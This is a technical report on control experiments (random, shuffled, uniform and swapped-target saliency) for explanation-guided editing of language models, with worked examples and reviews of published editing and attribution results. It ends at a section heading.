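# Random-saliency, swapped-target and placeholder controls for explanation-guided model editing

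## How explanation-guided editing works and why it needs controls

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, it computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the most probable continuation. When that continuation is wrong, developers can retrain the model, which is expensive, or they can edit it. Model editing means making a small change inside the model while trying to leave everything else as it was.

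Explanation-guided editing uses an explanation of a model's wrong output to choose what to change. The explanation usually consists of saliency scores, which measure how much each input token, neuron or weight mattered to the output. The scores may be used to pick the layer to edit, or to set the strength or direction of the change. If the scores correctly identify the cause of the error, the edit should fix that cause and change little else. But every such procedure also includes a step that makes the wanted token more likely, and this step alone may be enough to correct the output. A control is a second edit in which the explanation is deliberately spoiled or altered, to test how much of the result depends on it.

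Model edits change either weights or activations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and changing them affects every later input. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes afresh for each input. An activation edit adds something to them while the model runs, and removing the addition restores the original model. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) makes the same distinction between weight-level editors such as ROME and MEMIT, which write new facts into a model's weight matrices, and methods that intervene on activations at inference time.

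### The running example and its margin

Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet". The subject is "keys", so the verb should be "are", but suppose that a model gives a higher logit to "is", perhaps because the singular noun "cabinet" stands right before the verb. The target token t is then "are" and the alternative token a is "is". Their difference in logits is the margin:

m = z_t − z_a

Suppose m is −1 before the edit. A logit difference of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of e, or about 2.7 (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*), so the model rates "is" as about 2.7 times as likely as "are". Any edit that raises m above zero reverses the preference on this prompt, but the edit should make the model prefer "are" because of "keys". After "The key to the cabinets", the edited model should still continue with "is".

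The saliency scores in this example explain the margin rather than a single logit. Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced this contrastive form for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They argued that choosing a word combines many decisions, such as part of speech, number, tense and meaning, and that an ordinary explanation mixes the evidence for all of them. For the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" and the output "barking", an ordinary explanation typically puts most of the weight on "from", which only accounts for the "-ing" ending. Explaining why the model chose "barking" over "crying" highlights "dog", while explaining why it chose "barking" over "walking" highlights "stop".

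Yin and Neubig gave contrastive versions of three existing methods. One takes the size of the margin's gradient at each input token. Another erases a token and records how far the margin moves, which measures the effect directly but requires a fresh run of the model for every erasure. The version in use here is gradient × input. Let e_i be the embedding of the token at position i, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. Then

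s_i(t,a) = e_i · ∇(z_t − z_a)

where the gradient is with respect to e_i and the dot denotes the dot product. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), the gradient captures how sensitive the prediction is to each element of the input, and the product with the embedding converts that sensitivity into an estimate of importance. A positive score means that the token favours "are", a negative one that it favours "is". One would hope for a positive score on "keys" and a negative one on "cabinet".

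In this report, the target is always the token that the edit should promote. Yin and Neubig instead call the model's own prediction the target and the other token the foil, and Tan and colleagues also use "target" for the wrong token that the model produced. Their signs are therefore the reverse of the ones above.

Some evidence suggests that contrastive scores point to the right words. Yin and Neubig took five grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, and wrote rules to mark the word that determines the correct choice. For subject-verb agreement, that word is the subject. One of the constructions, "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", puts another noun between the subject and the verb, as in the example of the keys and the cabinet. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive scores agreed with the marked words better than the ordinary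 scores did overall, and in most cases better than random vectors, which the ordinary scores did not always beat. For most of the methods, the advantage grew as the marked word lay further from the verb. But agreement with grammar is not quite the same as faithfulness, which is agreement with what caused the output. A model that writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" has not followed the grammar, so a faithful explanation of that error need not point to the subject.

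Tan and colleagues applied contrastive scores to errors that models of up to 8 billion parameters made on ordinary benchmarks. They kept only the failures where replacing the first wrong token with a specific alternative returned the model to a correct path, which were 17% to 41% of the total, depending on the benchmark. In most of these cases on instruction following, agent tasks and coding, the input scores alone revealed a recognisable fault, most often too little weight on a relevant word. In mathematics, a substantial share stayed unexplained. An editor that relies on such scores therefore sometimes starts from an explanation with nothing useful in it.

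### From scores to a weight update

To turn scores into an edit one needs to know how each position in the prompt contributes to a change in the weights. Let W be one weight matrix in the model. It processes every position separately, and the gradient of the margin with respect to W is a sum with one term per position:

g = Σ_i u_i(t,a)

Each u_i is an outer product of two vectors: h_i, the input that W received at position i, and d_i, the gradient of the margin with respect to the output of W at that position. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, prove this decomposition for the usual training loss, and since it only requires the chain rule it holds for the margin as well. The generic explanation-guided edit weights the terms before adding them up:

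ΔW = η Σ_i w_i u_i(t,a)

Here η is the step size and w_i is computed from the saliency score s_i(t,a). An editor might set the negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum. If all the w_i are equal, the formula is ordinary gradient ascent on the margin and the explanation does not affect the edit.

For a small step, the change in the margin is approximately

Δm ≈ η Σ_i w_i c_i, with c_i = ⟨u_i, g⟩

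The angle brackets stand for the inner product of two matrices, the sum of the products of their matching entries. The numbers c_i add up to the squared length of g, which is positive whenever the gradient is not zero, so equal positive weights raise the margin. Non-negative random weights unrelated to the positions also raise it on average, because their expected effect is exactly that of equal weights with the same mean. The saliency scores can do better or worse than equal weights, but the margin can rise without them.

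As an invented example, let c_i be 0.1 for "The", 1.0 for "keys", 0.1 for "to", 0.3 for "the" and 2.5 for "cabinet", and let η be 1.5. An edit with all its weight on "keys" raises the margin by 1.5, from −1 to 0.5. Equal weights of 0.2 raise it by 1.2, to 0.2. Random weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 raise it by about 1.76, to 0.76. All three edits turn "is" into "are", and the random one raises the margin most because it happens to put the most weight on "cabinet", which has the largest c_i.

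The edits differ in what else they change. When W later receives another input h, the term for position i shifts its output by η w_i (h · h_i) d_i, so an edit written through "keys" or "cabinet" acts mainly on inputs that resemble the one at that word. The "cabinet" edit will therefore also push towards "are" after "The key to the cabinet", where "is" is correct. Testing a second prompt with a singular subject might separate a good explanation from a bad one, which a single prompt cannot do.

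How much the weights w_i can change the edit also depends on the layer. Katz and colleagues measured the vectors that correspond to d_i in GPT-2 XL, using the ordinary training loss. The large vectors were at the subject's tokens in the early layers and at the prompt's last token around the second quarter of the layers. Most others were close to zero. In the final feed-forward layer, only the last position has a non-zero term, so the scores could change only the size of an explanation-guided edit to that layer (or its sign, if scores can be negative).

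The formula weights a position in a middle layer by the saliency of the input token at that position. This is another approximation, and arguably a rough one, because attention, the part of the model that moves information between positions, has usually mixed the tokens by then. The hidden state at "cabinet", for example, may already contain the fact that the subject is plural.

### Steering with attribution: GrAInS

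Published methods depart from the generic formula. For example, GrAInS (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025, *GRAINS*) edits activations in language models and in models that also take images, and it uses saliency to decide which tokens to mask.

The procedure starts from about 50 prompts, each with a preferred and a dispreferred answer, such as a true and a false one. For each prompt, it subtracts the log-probability of the dispreferred answer from that of the preferred one. For single-token answers this difference equals the margin m, because the softmax's normalising term cancels; for longer answers it is the natural extension of m. The attribution method is Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real prompt and accumulates the gradients at each step. Nguyen and colleagues prefer it to a single gradient because gradients can shrink when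 a model is already confident, even for tokens critical to the answer. Summing over each embedding's dimensions gives one signed score per token.

In the text experiments, the method then picks the three tokens with the highest positive scores and the three with the most negative scores. It makes two damaged copies of the prompt, each with one of these groups replaced by the baseline. In the running example, "keys" would ideally be missing from one copy and "cabinet" from the other. The model runs on all three prompts, and at every layer the method subtracts each damaged copy's last-token activation from the original's. This gives two difference vectors per prompt and layer, one for the contribution of the helpful tokens and one for that of the harmful tokens.

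For each group, principal component analysis reduces the differences from all the prompts to one vector, the direction along which they vary most. The steering vector for the layer is v = v⁺ − v⁻, where v⁺ and v⁻ are the vectors for the two groups. A principal component has no inherent sign, so anyone reimplementing the method has to choose each vector's sign before subtracting. During generation, GrAInS adds λv to the activation at every position in every layer, where λ sets the strength, and rescales the result to the activation's original length.

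On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, accuracy rose from 34.15% to 47.37% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 51.41% to 59.85% for Qwen2.5-7B. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, hardly changed, with Llama's going from 69.27% to 69.15%. A vector built from one toxicity dataset also lowered toxicity on another, from 4.18 to 1.15 for Qwen, while the best competing method in that comparison reached 2.89.

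Nguyen and colleagues also ran the pipeline with randomly chosen tokens. The Llama model then reached 38.47% on TruthfulQA, which suggests that about two thirds of the improvement came from the choice of tokens and the rest from other parts of the pipeline. On FaithEval, which tests whether answers stick to a given context, random tokens lowered accuracy slightly, from 68.00% to 67.29%, while Integrated Gradients raised it to 70.94%. The figures for the toxicity test Toxigen are harder to use because the unedited model scores 51.19% in the main comparison and 48.10% in this one. The contrast between two answers mattered less than the choice of tokens on TruthfulQA, where the Llama model still reached 45.29% when the attribution explained the probability of one answer alone.

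### Choosing the layer: attribution-guided rectification

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores only to select the layer, and a separate procedure makes the edit. The experiments cover only image classifiers. The main one uses a Trojaned model. An attacker has added a faint logo to a small share of the training images and given them a false label, so the trained network assigns the attacker's class to any picture with the logo.

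The repair needs a corrupted image and a clean version of it. It treats each layer as a memory that maps an input feature, the key k, to an output feature, the value. The edit should make the corrupted image's key produce the clean image's value. To choose which layer to edit, Yang and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients along a path from the corrupted image to the clean one and compute attributions at every internal layer. Each layer's attributions add up to the same total, the change in the network's prediction between the two images, so the layers are on a common scale but the total cannot rank them. The method therefore multiplies the attributions by C⁻¹k, the direction in which the edit can act, and uses the size of the result as the layer's score. C is a matrix that summarises the keys the layer normally receives.

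The layer with the highest score gets a rank-one edit, a change to the weight matrix that consists of a single outer product:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

An optimisation finds the vector Λ that brings the output closest to the clean value, and the factor C⁻¹ limits interference with the layer's existing associations. The procedure then compares the two predictions again, recomputes the layer scores and repeats the edit, possibly in a different layer. It stops when the gap between the predictions is small enough or when overall accuracy has fallen by more than a set limit, which is 3% in the Trojan experiments.

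With one clean image, this reduced the attack's success rate on the CIFAR-10 dataset from 99.94% to 1.34%. A static variant that always edits the last layer, without any attribution, reduced it to 2.57%. On ImageNet, a larger dataset, the success rate fell from 87.24% to 3.01% with the static variant and 1.61% with the full method. The static variant kept more of the overall accuracy there, 67.87% against 66.77%. Nearly all of the repair therefore comes from the rank-one edit. Attribution helps more in harder cases. With another logo on ImageNet, the success rate after editing was 15.24% for the static variant and 6.15% for the full method.

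Yang and colleagues also tested the layer scores directly, by editing every layer in turn and checking whether the highest-scoring layer was the best one to edit. It was in 80% of cases for two families of networks, with five trained networks each, and in 50% for a third family, with two. Comparing the full method with the static variant does not isolate the quality of the scores, because the full method may work on several layers while the static variant works only on the last.

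### Success, generalisation and locality

Both pipelines are evaluated on more than one measure, and an explanation may matter for one but not another. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) set out the three standard measures in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*. Edit success, which they call reliability, means that the edited model gives the new output on the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation means that it also gives the new output on prompts with the same meaning. Locality means that it keeps its old outputs on unrelated prompts.

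In the running example, the edit succeeds if the model predicts "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Generalisation could mean also predicting "are" after "The keys for the cabinet" or, as a harder test, after "The labels on the bottle". Locality covers unrelated prompts, but the informative ones are close to the edit. For example, the model should still predict "is" after both "The key to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinets".

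Whether an edit counts as successful depends on the scoring rule. One common rule requires only that the new answer be more probable than the old one, which for single tokens means m > 0. Even with a positive margin, the model may not output "are", since some third word may have a higher logit than both. A stricter rule requires that the model produce the new answer. Pohl and colleagues compared four editors on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts for models to adopt. On GPT-J, MEMIT came first under the lenient rule and last when the score was the average share of the new answer's tokens that the model ranked as most probable.

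### Rival causes of a successful edit

The most obvious reason an edit might succeed without a good explanation is that editing pushes the model towards the target. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models with statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" (it is French), then tested prompts ending in "is not", where answering "English" contradicts the edit. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and their version of CounterFact, the model produced the target in 98.2% of the ordinary tests and 69.4% of the negated ones. When they negated the statement in the edit and left the test prompt affirmative, the model produced the target in 81.5% of tests. The eight other editors behaved similarly on this dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that editors tie the subject to the target and largely bypass the words in between.

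That conclusion seems too strong for Wiki-Counterfact, another of their four datasets, where MEMIT fell from 77.5% to 6.2% on the negated test, though negating the edit still left it at 43.6%. Language models may also handle "not" poorly for reasons unrelated to editing. However severe the problem is, an explanation-guided editing procedure that raises one token's probability regardless of context will pass a test of edit success.

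Katz and colleagues built almost exactly such a procedure, called "forward pass shift". It runs the model once, takes the input to a chosen layer at the last token, and adds the outer product of that input and the target token's embedding to the weights. It uses no saliency scores or backward pass. On 1,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, it succeeded in 99.4% of cases, the same rate as ROME, which relies on an analysis of where the model stores facts. On paraphrases, it reached 41.6%, compared with 71.9% for ROME. Accuracy on neighbouring prompts, which the edit should leave alone, was 11.2% before any edit, 10.9% after ROME and 6.0% after the shift. If explanations help with editing, the benefit will probably show up on paraphrases and neighbouring prompts.

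The size of an edit can also account for a change in accuracy. In the generic formula, scores with a larger sum produce a larger update, which moves the margin further even if the scores favour the wrong positions. In GrAInS, changing the strength λ alone has a marked effect. On TruthfulQA, the Llama model improved up to a λ of 6 and then began to decline, while Qwen kept improving up to 10. Two edits of different strength can therefore differ in accuracy even when their explanations are equally good.

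The choice of layer can matter just as much. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) compares editing a predefined layer, a layer picked by a selection algorithm, and the picked layer together with its neighbours. Performance improves in that order, but adding the neighbours also means editing more of the model. A similar ambiguity affects *ACE* (2025), an attribution-guided editor for questions that require several facts. Leaving out the edits to its two most important "value" layers reduced performance by 40.45%, but it also made the edit smaller.

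A layer can also matter for the output without being the best one to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. It compares causal tracing, which locates factual recall by intervening on internal states, with the results of editing each range of layers. The two rankings of layers agree almost perfectly in LLaDA (correlation 0.98) but only weakly in Dream (0.33). Editing in Dream works well across a broad range of layers, so an editor could choose a layer there using quite poor scores and still succeed.

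Regularisation, meaning any device that restrains the edit, can account for good locality. The rescaling step in GrAInS is an example. Qwen's MMLU score after steering was 74.29% with rescaling and 70.65% without it, compared with 74.58% for the unedited model. The matrix C and the accuracy budget serve the same purpose in attribution-guided rectification. All of these would protect unrelated behaviour even if the saliency scores were noise.

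Finally, the explanation-guided edit may simply have received more optimisation, through more steps, more attempts or a more careful search for settings. Pohl and colleagues tuned one of their editors, a form of light fine-tuning called LoRA, for batches of 16 edits. At that batch size, on GPT-J, it beat the other three editors on the RippleEdits dataset when scored on generated text, but its accuracy of 0.537 was slightly below the unedited model's 0.543.

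### What each control changes

Each control below changes one part of the edit and keeps the others the same. The following sections cover how to draw random scores, how swapping tokens affects the algebra, and which tokens can serve as placeholders.

| Control | What it changes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random-saliency | Random or shuffled numbers take the place of the real saliency scores. | The two tokens, the vectors u_i, the layer and the number of steps stay the same. |
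| Swapped-target | The target and the alternative trade places, so that "is" becomes the token to promote. | The prompt, the attribution method, the layer and the step size stay the same. |
| Placeholder | A token meant to carry no relevant content stands in for either the target or the alternative. | The other token, the prompt, the layer and the step size stay the same. |
| Uniform-saliency | Every position receives the same score. | The two tokens, the vectors u_i, the layer and the number of steps stay the same. |

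None of these replacements alone keeps the size of the edit constant. In the running example, a weight of 1 on "keys" and weights of 0.2 on all five positions have the same sum, but the updates generally differ in length because the vectors u_i have different lengths and partly cancel when they point in different directions. To make a matched control, the experimenter rescales the control's update to the length of the real one, applies it to the same layer with the same regularisation, and tunes its settings with the same number of trials.

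## Randomising the saliency scores

In a random-saliency control, the experimenter chooses which scores to randomise, shuffles them or draws new ones, and keeps the rest of the edit the same. One set of random scores may do well or badly by luck, so the experimenter repeats the edit with many sets and compares the real edit with all the random ones on edit success, generalisation and locality.

The control depends on how the editor uses the scores. In the generic formula, they set the weight w_i of each position in the prompt, so the control shuffles them across positions. For an editor that selects neurons, the control selects random neurons, and for one that masks single weights, it uses a random mask. Some editors use the scores twice, for example to choose a layer and then to weight the tokens. Randomising one use at a time is better, because randomising both at once would not show which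 one mattered.

### Shuffled, new and equal scores

Shuffling reassigns the real scores to different tokens, so their sum, spread and number of negative values stay the same. Drawing new scores, for example from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, generally changes all three.

In the running example, where the margin starts at −1, the real edit puts all its weight on "keys". A shuffle moves that weight to one of the five words at random. The margin then rises by 0.15 for "The" or "to", 0.45 for "the", 1.5 for "keys" and 3.75 for "cabinet". Two of the five possible shuffles, those to "keys" and "cabinet", turn "is" into "are", and the shuffle to "keys" is the same as the real edit.

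Drawing five new numbers between 0 and 1 and dividing them by their sum gives much flatter weights. Only one such draw in 24 puts more than half of the weight on a single word. The margin rises by 1.2 on average under both methods, but the rise is usually closer to that average with new draws. A control with new scores therefore changes both how concentrated the weights are and which words receive them, and the real edit may beat it for either reason.

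The uniform-saliency control gives every token the same score. In this example, equal weights always correct the verb, because the margin ends at 0.2, while a shuffle corrects it only two times in five. An edit can therefore succeed more often than most shuffles without succeeding more often than equal weights. The uniform control tests whether the edit needs an explanation at all, while shuffling keeps the scores as uneven as the real ones and tests whether it matters which tokens get the high scores.

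If an editor only picks the k highest-scoring tokens, equal scores are useless because they don't rank the tokens. Shuffling the scores and drawing new random ones are equivalent for such an editor, since both make every set of k tokens equally likely to be picked. The two methods can differ when an editor also uses the scores' signs. GrAInS, for example, needs both positive and negative scores, but random numbers between 0 and 1 would all be positive.

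### Matching the number and the layer

A random edit should change as many items as the real one. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the number of neurons changed by FiNE, an editor that rewrites facts through single neurons in the feed-forward layers. FiNE scores each neuron by multiplying its activation at the prompt's last token by its effect on the logit of the model's current answer. It selects the highest-scoring neurons, about 20 per fact in GPT-J, and optimises a vector to add to each neuron's output weights. When the number of neurons per answer token rose from 1 to 20 on LLaMA-2, generalisation mostly improved and locality tended to fall slightly. If the real and random edits changed different numbers of neurons, that alone could produce a difference on either measure.

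As a control, Pan and colleagues kept the editing procedure but replaced the located neurons with random ones. On LLaMA-3, both versions succeeded in 100% of edits, but when the prompt used another name for the subject, accuracy was 89.6% with the located neurons and 79.0% with random ones. This accuracy fell from 89.8% to 73.9% on LLaMA-2 and from 90.6% to 60.8% on GPT-J. GPT-J was also the only model on which the edit success rate dropped much, from 99.8% to 85.6%.

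Using random neurons had mixed effects on locality. Accuracy on other facts about the same subject fell from 90.5% to 84.1% on LLaMA-3 but rose from 84.2% to 85.0% on GPT-J. The rise on GPT-J is weak evidence in favour of random neurons, because an edit that fails more often also has fewer chances to disturb other facts.

Part of FiNE's advantage may come from its choice of layers, since the located neurons lie mostly in the higher ones. When Pan and colleagues restricted FiNE to layer 5 of LLaMA-2, the located neurons reached 73.7% on the alternative names, practically the same as the random neurons. In layer 20 they reached 87.3%. Unless the random neurons come from the same layers as the located ones, the comparison cannot separate the choice of neuron from the choice of layer. (ROME lost only 2.0 to 5.5 points on this measure without its localisation step.)

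A layer-matched control selects items at random, taking the same number from each layer as were selected using the real scores. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, applied this control to the rows of a model's weight matrices. Each row produces one of the matrix's outputs, and the edit sets the selected rows to zero. In one experiment, they zeroed the 30% of rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B that a scoring method ranked as least important. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The intact model's perplexity is 10.58.

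Perplexity rose to 762,286 with rows drawn at random from the whole model, but only to 830 with rows chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. Random rows with LRP's number of rows in each layer gave 459, so in this test LRP's whole advantage over random selection came from how it distributed the rows over the layers. Integrated Gradients did carry information about individual rows, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301 for its own layer-matched control.

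Eswar and colleagues also averaged the two methods' rankings, which brought perplexity down to 66. When they shuffled the Integrated Gradients ranks before averaging, perplexity was 119. They conclude that averaging itself does not explain the benefit. But 119 is far closer to 66 than to LRP's 830, so most of the improvement over LRP alone remained after the shuffle.

### Matching the size and the frequency

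Instead of rescaling the random update to the length of the real one, we can adjust the step size until both edits raise the margin equally. In the running example, an edit through "cabinet" needs a step size of 0.6 to produce the rise of 1.5 that "keys" produces with a step size of 1.5. Matching the rise in the margin is more useful for comparing locality because it shows which edit does less damage for the same effect, while matching lengths shows which edit raises the margin more for the same amount of change.

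If the edit acts on particular vocabulary tokens, their frequency matters too. Changing the logit of a word that the model hardly ever considers will do little, even if the word is badly chosen. Fan, Wang and colleagues therefore matched their random tokens by frequency in *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026). They studied Ouro-1.4B, a looped transformer, which applies the same stack of layers several times to every token. It was trained with four loops. With more loops, its answers get worse and fill up with "Wait" and "Hmm" until the model reaches its token limit.

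Fan and colleagues had an AI agent look for a repair in the weights. The resulting edit increases every feed-forward layer's contribution by 10% and reduces the output weights, and therefore the logits, of five tokens that spell "wait" or "Hmm" by 20%. The agent found these tokens by reading the model's answers, without saliency scores, but the control works the same way as it would for tokens that an explanation had selected.

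The control keeps the larger feed-forward contributions but shrinks the logits of five random tokens instead of the hesitation tokens. Each random token was matched to a hesitation token and had appeared 0.8 to 1.25 times as often in the original model's answers to practice problems. One hesitation token had not appeared in those answers, so its match was drawn from the other tokens that had not appeared. The five tokens drawn were "equations", "TED", "this", "b" and "last".

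At eight loops, mean accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks was 57.5% with the hesitation tokens, 51.6% with the random ones, and 53.4% with the output weights unedited. The random edit did slight harm, so comparing the real edit only with this control would overstate its benefit. At twelve loops, accuracy was 28.3% with the hesitation tokens, 21.0% with the random ones, and 20.9% with no edit.

Frequency matching made little difference. At eight loops, the matched draw trailed the real edit by 5.9 points. An earlier draw, which only required that no token be more common than the most frequent hesitation token, trailed it by about 5.5.

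### Settings tuned on the real scores

Most editors have settings such as the step size or the number of items to change. If an experimenter tunes these settings for the real scores and reuses them for the random scores, the control may fail because the settings do not suit it.

A second experiment by Eswar and colleagues, which aimed to make an instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests, shows how large this effect can be. The scores explain a margin between tokens that open a refusal ("Unfortunately") and tokens that open a compliant answer ("Sure"). A row scores highly if it favours compliance more on harmful prompts than on similar harmless ones. A penalty of adjustable strength λ lowers the score of rows that matter for predicting ordinary text. The edit sets the highest-scoring fraction k of the rows to zero.

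For each of five kinds of harmful request, Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of λ and k. Among the combinations where the model refused at most 10% of the harmless prompts and its perplexity stayed below 100, they kept the one with the most refusals. They then built three layer-matched random masks with the same number of rows. They also ran a random selection with its own search for k but no layer matching. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each edited model refused.

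| Kind of request | LRP scores | Layer-matched random rows, mean of three | Layer-matched random rows, highest of three | Random rows with their own k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% | 36.0% | 29.8% |
| Adult | 49.8% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 12.0% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 6.6% |

The real scores beat each control by more than 40 points in every row of the table. But the medical control rises from 0.3% to 12.0% when k, the percentage of the model's rows removed, is chosen separately for the random scores. For medical and legal requests, the search settled on 10% with the real scores and 2% with the random ones. Removing 10% of the rows at random probably breaks the model, and a broken model does not write refusals. In the much smaller LLaMA-3.2-1B, it raised perplexity from 16.5 to about 11,400.

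The real mask does less damage partly because the penalty λ keeps it away from the rows that matter most for ordinary text. The random masks are built without this penalty, so some of the 76-point difference on medical requests may come from the penalty rather than from the explanation of refusal. A stricter control would keep the penalty and shuffle only the part of the score that compares harmful with harmless prompts.

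The unedited model already refused 48.8% of the hate prompts, so the random masks lowered the refusal rate. With the real edit, the rate is 54 points above the random-mask control but only about 33 points above the unedited model.

The simplest remedy for tuning bias is to search for the best settings separately for the random scores. Fan and colleagues ran a separate search for a baseline that multiplies every feed-forward layer's contribution by one constant. They tried five constants on practice problems and chose one by a rule they had fixed in advance. The chosen constant, 1.05, reached 52.6% at eight loops, compared with 57.5% for the agent's edit. This baseline resembles a uniform-saliency control because it doesn't select where to edit, though it does not start from scores. If separate searches are impractical, the experimenter can fix the settings before running either version.

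### Overlap with the real selection

A random selection can include some of the items that the real scores selected. If both sets contain k of n items, each item selected by the real scores has a k/n chance of being in the random set, so the two sets share k²/n items on average. With 4 of 20 tokens, the average overlap is 0.8 of a token, or a fifth of the selection. With a mask that covers half of a model's weights, on average half of the randomly selected weights are also in the real mask.

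A random selection can include some of the items that the real explanation selected. Suppose the explanation selects k of n items, the benefit of an edit is the sum of the benefits of its items, and only the selected items have any benefit. A random selection of k items then keeps k/n of the benefit on average, so the experiment shows only 1 − k/n of the true difference. If the explanation selects half of the items, for example, the control removes only half of the benefit. A dense selection can therefore hide a good explanation, whereas a random draw will almost never include any of the 20 neurons that FiNE selects from several hundred thousand.

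Eswar and colleagues measured about as much overlap between LRP and random rows as chance predicts. They define overlap as the number of shared rows divided by the number of rows in either set. For two unrelated sets that each hold a fraction f of all rows, the expected overlap is about f/(2 − f), which is 0.5% for f = 1% and 17.6% for f = 30%. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, they found about 0.5% and between 17% and 18%. But small overlap does not guarantee that a selection will fail. The top 1% of rows chosen by LRP and by Integrated Gradients overlapped by only 3% to 6%, and both methods made the models refuse.

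Reducing k for both the real and random edits is usually a better way to reduce the overlap than excluding the real items from the random draw. Exclusion changes almost nothing when selections are sparse. With a 50% mask, it leaves only the complement of the real mask, which contains the weights the explanation ranked lowest. The real edit is then compared with the worst selection according to the explanation, which is much easier to beat than a random one.

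Overlap between random and gradient-based token choices probably weakens the contrast between them in MiCE. This precursor of explanation-guided model editing changes the input text instead of the model. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) look for the smallest rewording that makes a classifier change its prediction to a chosen alternative. They first train a second language model to fill in masked text to fit a given label, masking the 20% to 55% of tokens with the largest gradients. This second model then rewrites parts of the input until the classifier's prediction changes.

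As a control, Ross and colleagues masked random stretches of text during training. A random mask of the density they used shares between a fifth and a half of its tokens with the gradient mask, but the results still differed. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews, both versions changed the prediction every time, but the one trained with random masks had to alter 25.7% of the words, compared with 17.3% for gradient masks. On RACE, a reading-comprehension test, using random masks instead of gradient masks reduced the share of changed predictions from 91.5% to 79.9% and raised the share of altered words from 33.1% to 44.0%.

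### Repeating the draw

With M sets of random scores, the experimenter counts the number b that do at least as well as the real scores and computes

p = (b + 1) / (M + 1)

If the real scores are no better than random ones, the real result is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all M + 1 results, so its chance of finishing in the top b + 1 is p. The formula counts ties against the real scores, which makes it slightly cautious. With a single random draw, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 draws, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. The calculation also assumes that real and random scores are treated the same way, so tuning the settings on the real scores makes p too small.

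For an editor, one draw should be one complete run over all the test prompts, summarised in one number such as average accuracy. A single short prompt can hardly give a significant result. In the running example, two of the five possible shuffles raise the margin at least as much as the real edit does, so more draws cannot bring p much below 0.4.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, use this formula to test explanations without editing the model. They keep the tokens that an explanation ranks highest, delete or replace the others, and measure how much of the model's original confidence remains. They then repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. In their example, a model rates the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78. The score is 0.72 with only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left and 0.50 for an empty input, so the two words retain 79%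 of the signal.

In the illustration, the pair "gorgeous" and "seductive" beats 46 of the 50 random sets. Basu and Chakraborty interpret the 92% win rate as strong faithfulness. By their own formula, however, b is 4 and p is 5/51, or about 0.098, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The phrase is also too short for p to be much lower, because its five words form only ten pairs and about five of the 50 random sets will be the same pair. When Basu and Chakraborty replace the other words instead of deleting them, the win rate falls to 68%, which corresponds to a p of 0.33.

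Win rates are more informative as averages. Basu and Chakraborty call an explanation method faithful if its average win rate exceeds 60%. For a single text, beating 30 of 50 random sets gives a p of 0.41, which is no evidence that the explanation is better than random selection. Over 500 independent texts, chance would move the average only about 1.3 points from 50%, so 60% is strong evidence that the method beats random selection in general, though not on any particular text. Averages also reveal when a method does worse than chance. With deletion, the average win rate was below 50% in 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and explanation method.

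Basu and Chakraborty also report results for single texts on BERT, an older and smaller model. In 17 of 20 combinations of dataset and explanation method, no text reached significance. Part of the reason may be the number of draws. They used 100 random sets here, so no p-value could be lower than 1/101. They also corrected for testing many texts at once, at a level of 0.10. If that correction covers all 500 texts of a dataset, no text can count as significant unless at least 50 do. In that case, a few dozen explanations could beat every random set and the reported rate would still be 0%.

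The editing studies used far fewer draws. Eswar and colleagues drew three layer-matched masks for each kind of request, so the lowest possible p is 0.25 for each. The real mask outperformed all three in each of the five cases. If the cases were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be about 0.001, but the masks for hate and crime share many rows. The differences exceed 40 points, so the conclusion hardly depends on the exact probability.

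Fan and colleagues compared their edit with one frequency-matched draw of random tokens and report p < 0.0001. They calculated this p-value by randomly reversing the difference between the two models on each mathematics problem, so it measures whether the result would hold for other problems. It shows that the hesitation tokens are better than the tokens in that draw, "equations", "TED", "this", "b" and "last". The evidence on how they compare with random tokens in general comes from only two draws, this one and the earlier unmatched one. Another 18 draws would have tested this much better.

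## When random or shuffled explanations work nearly as well

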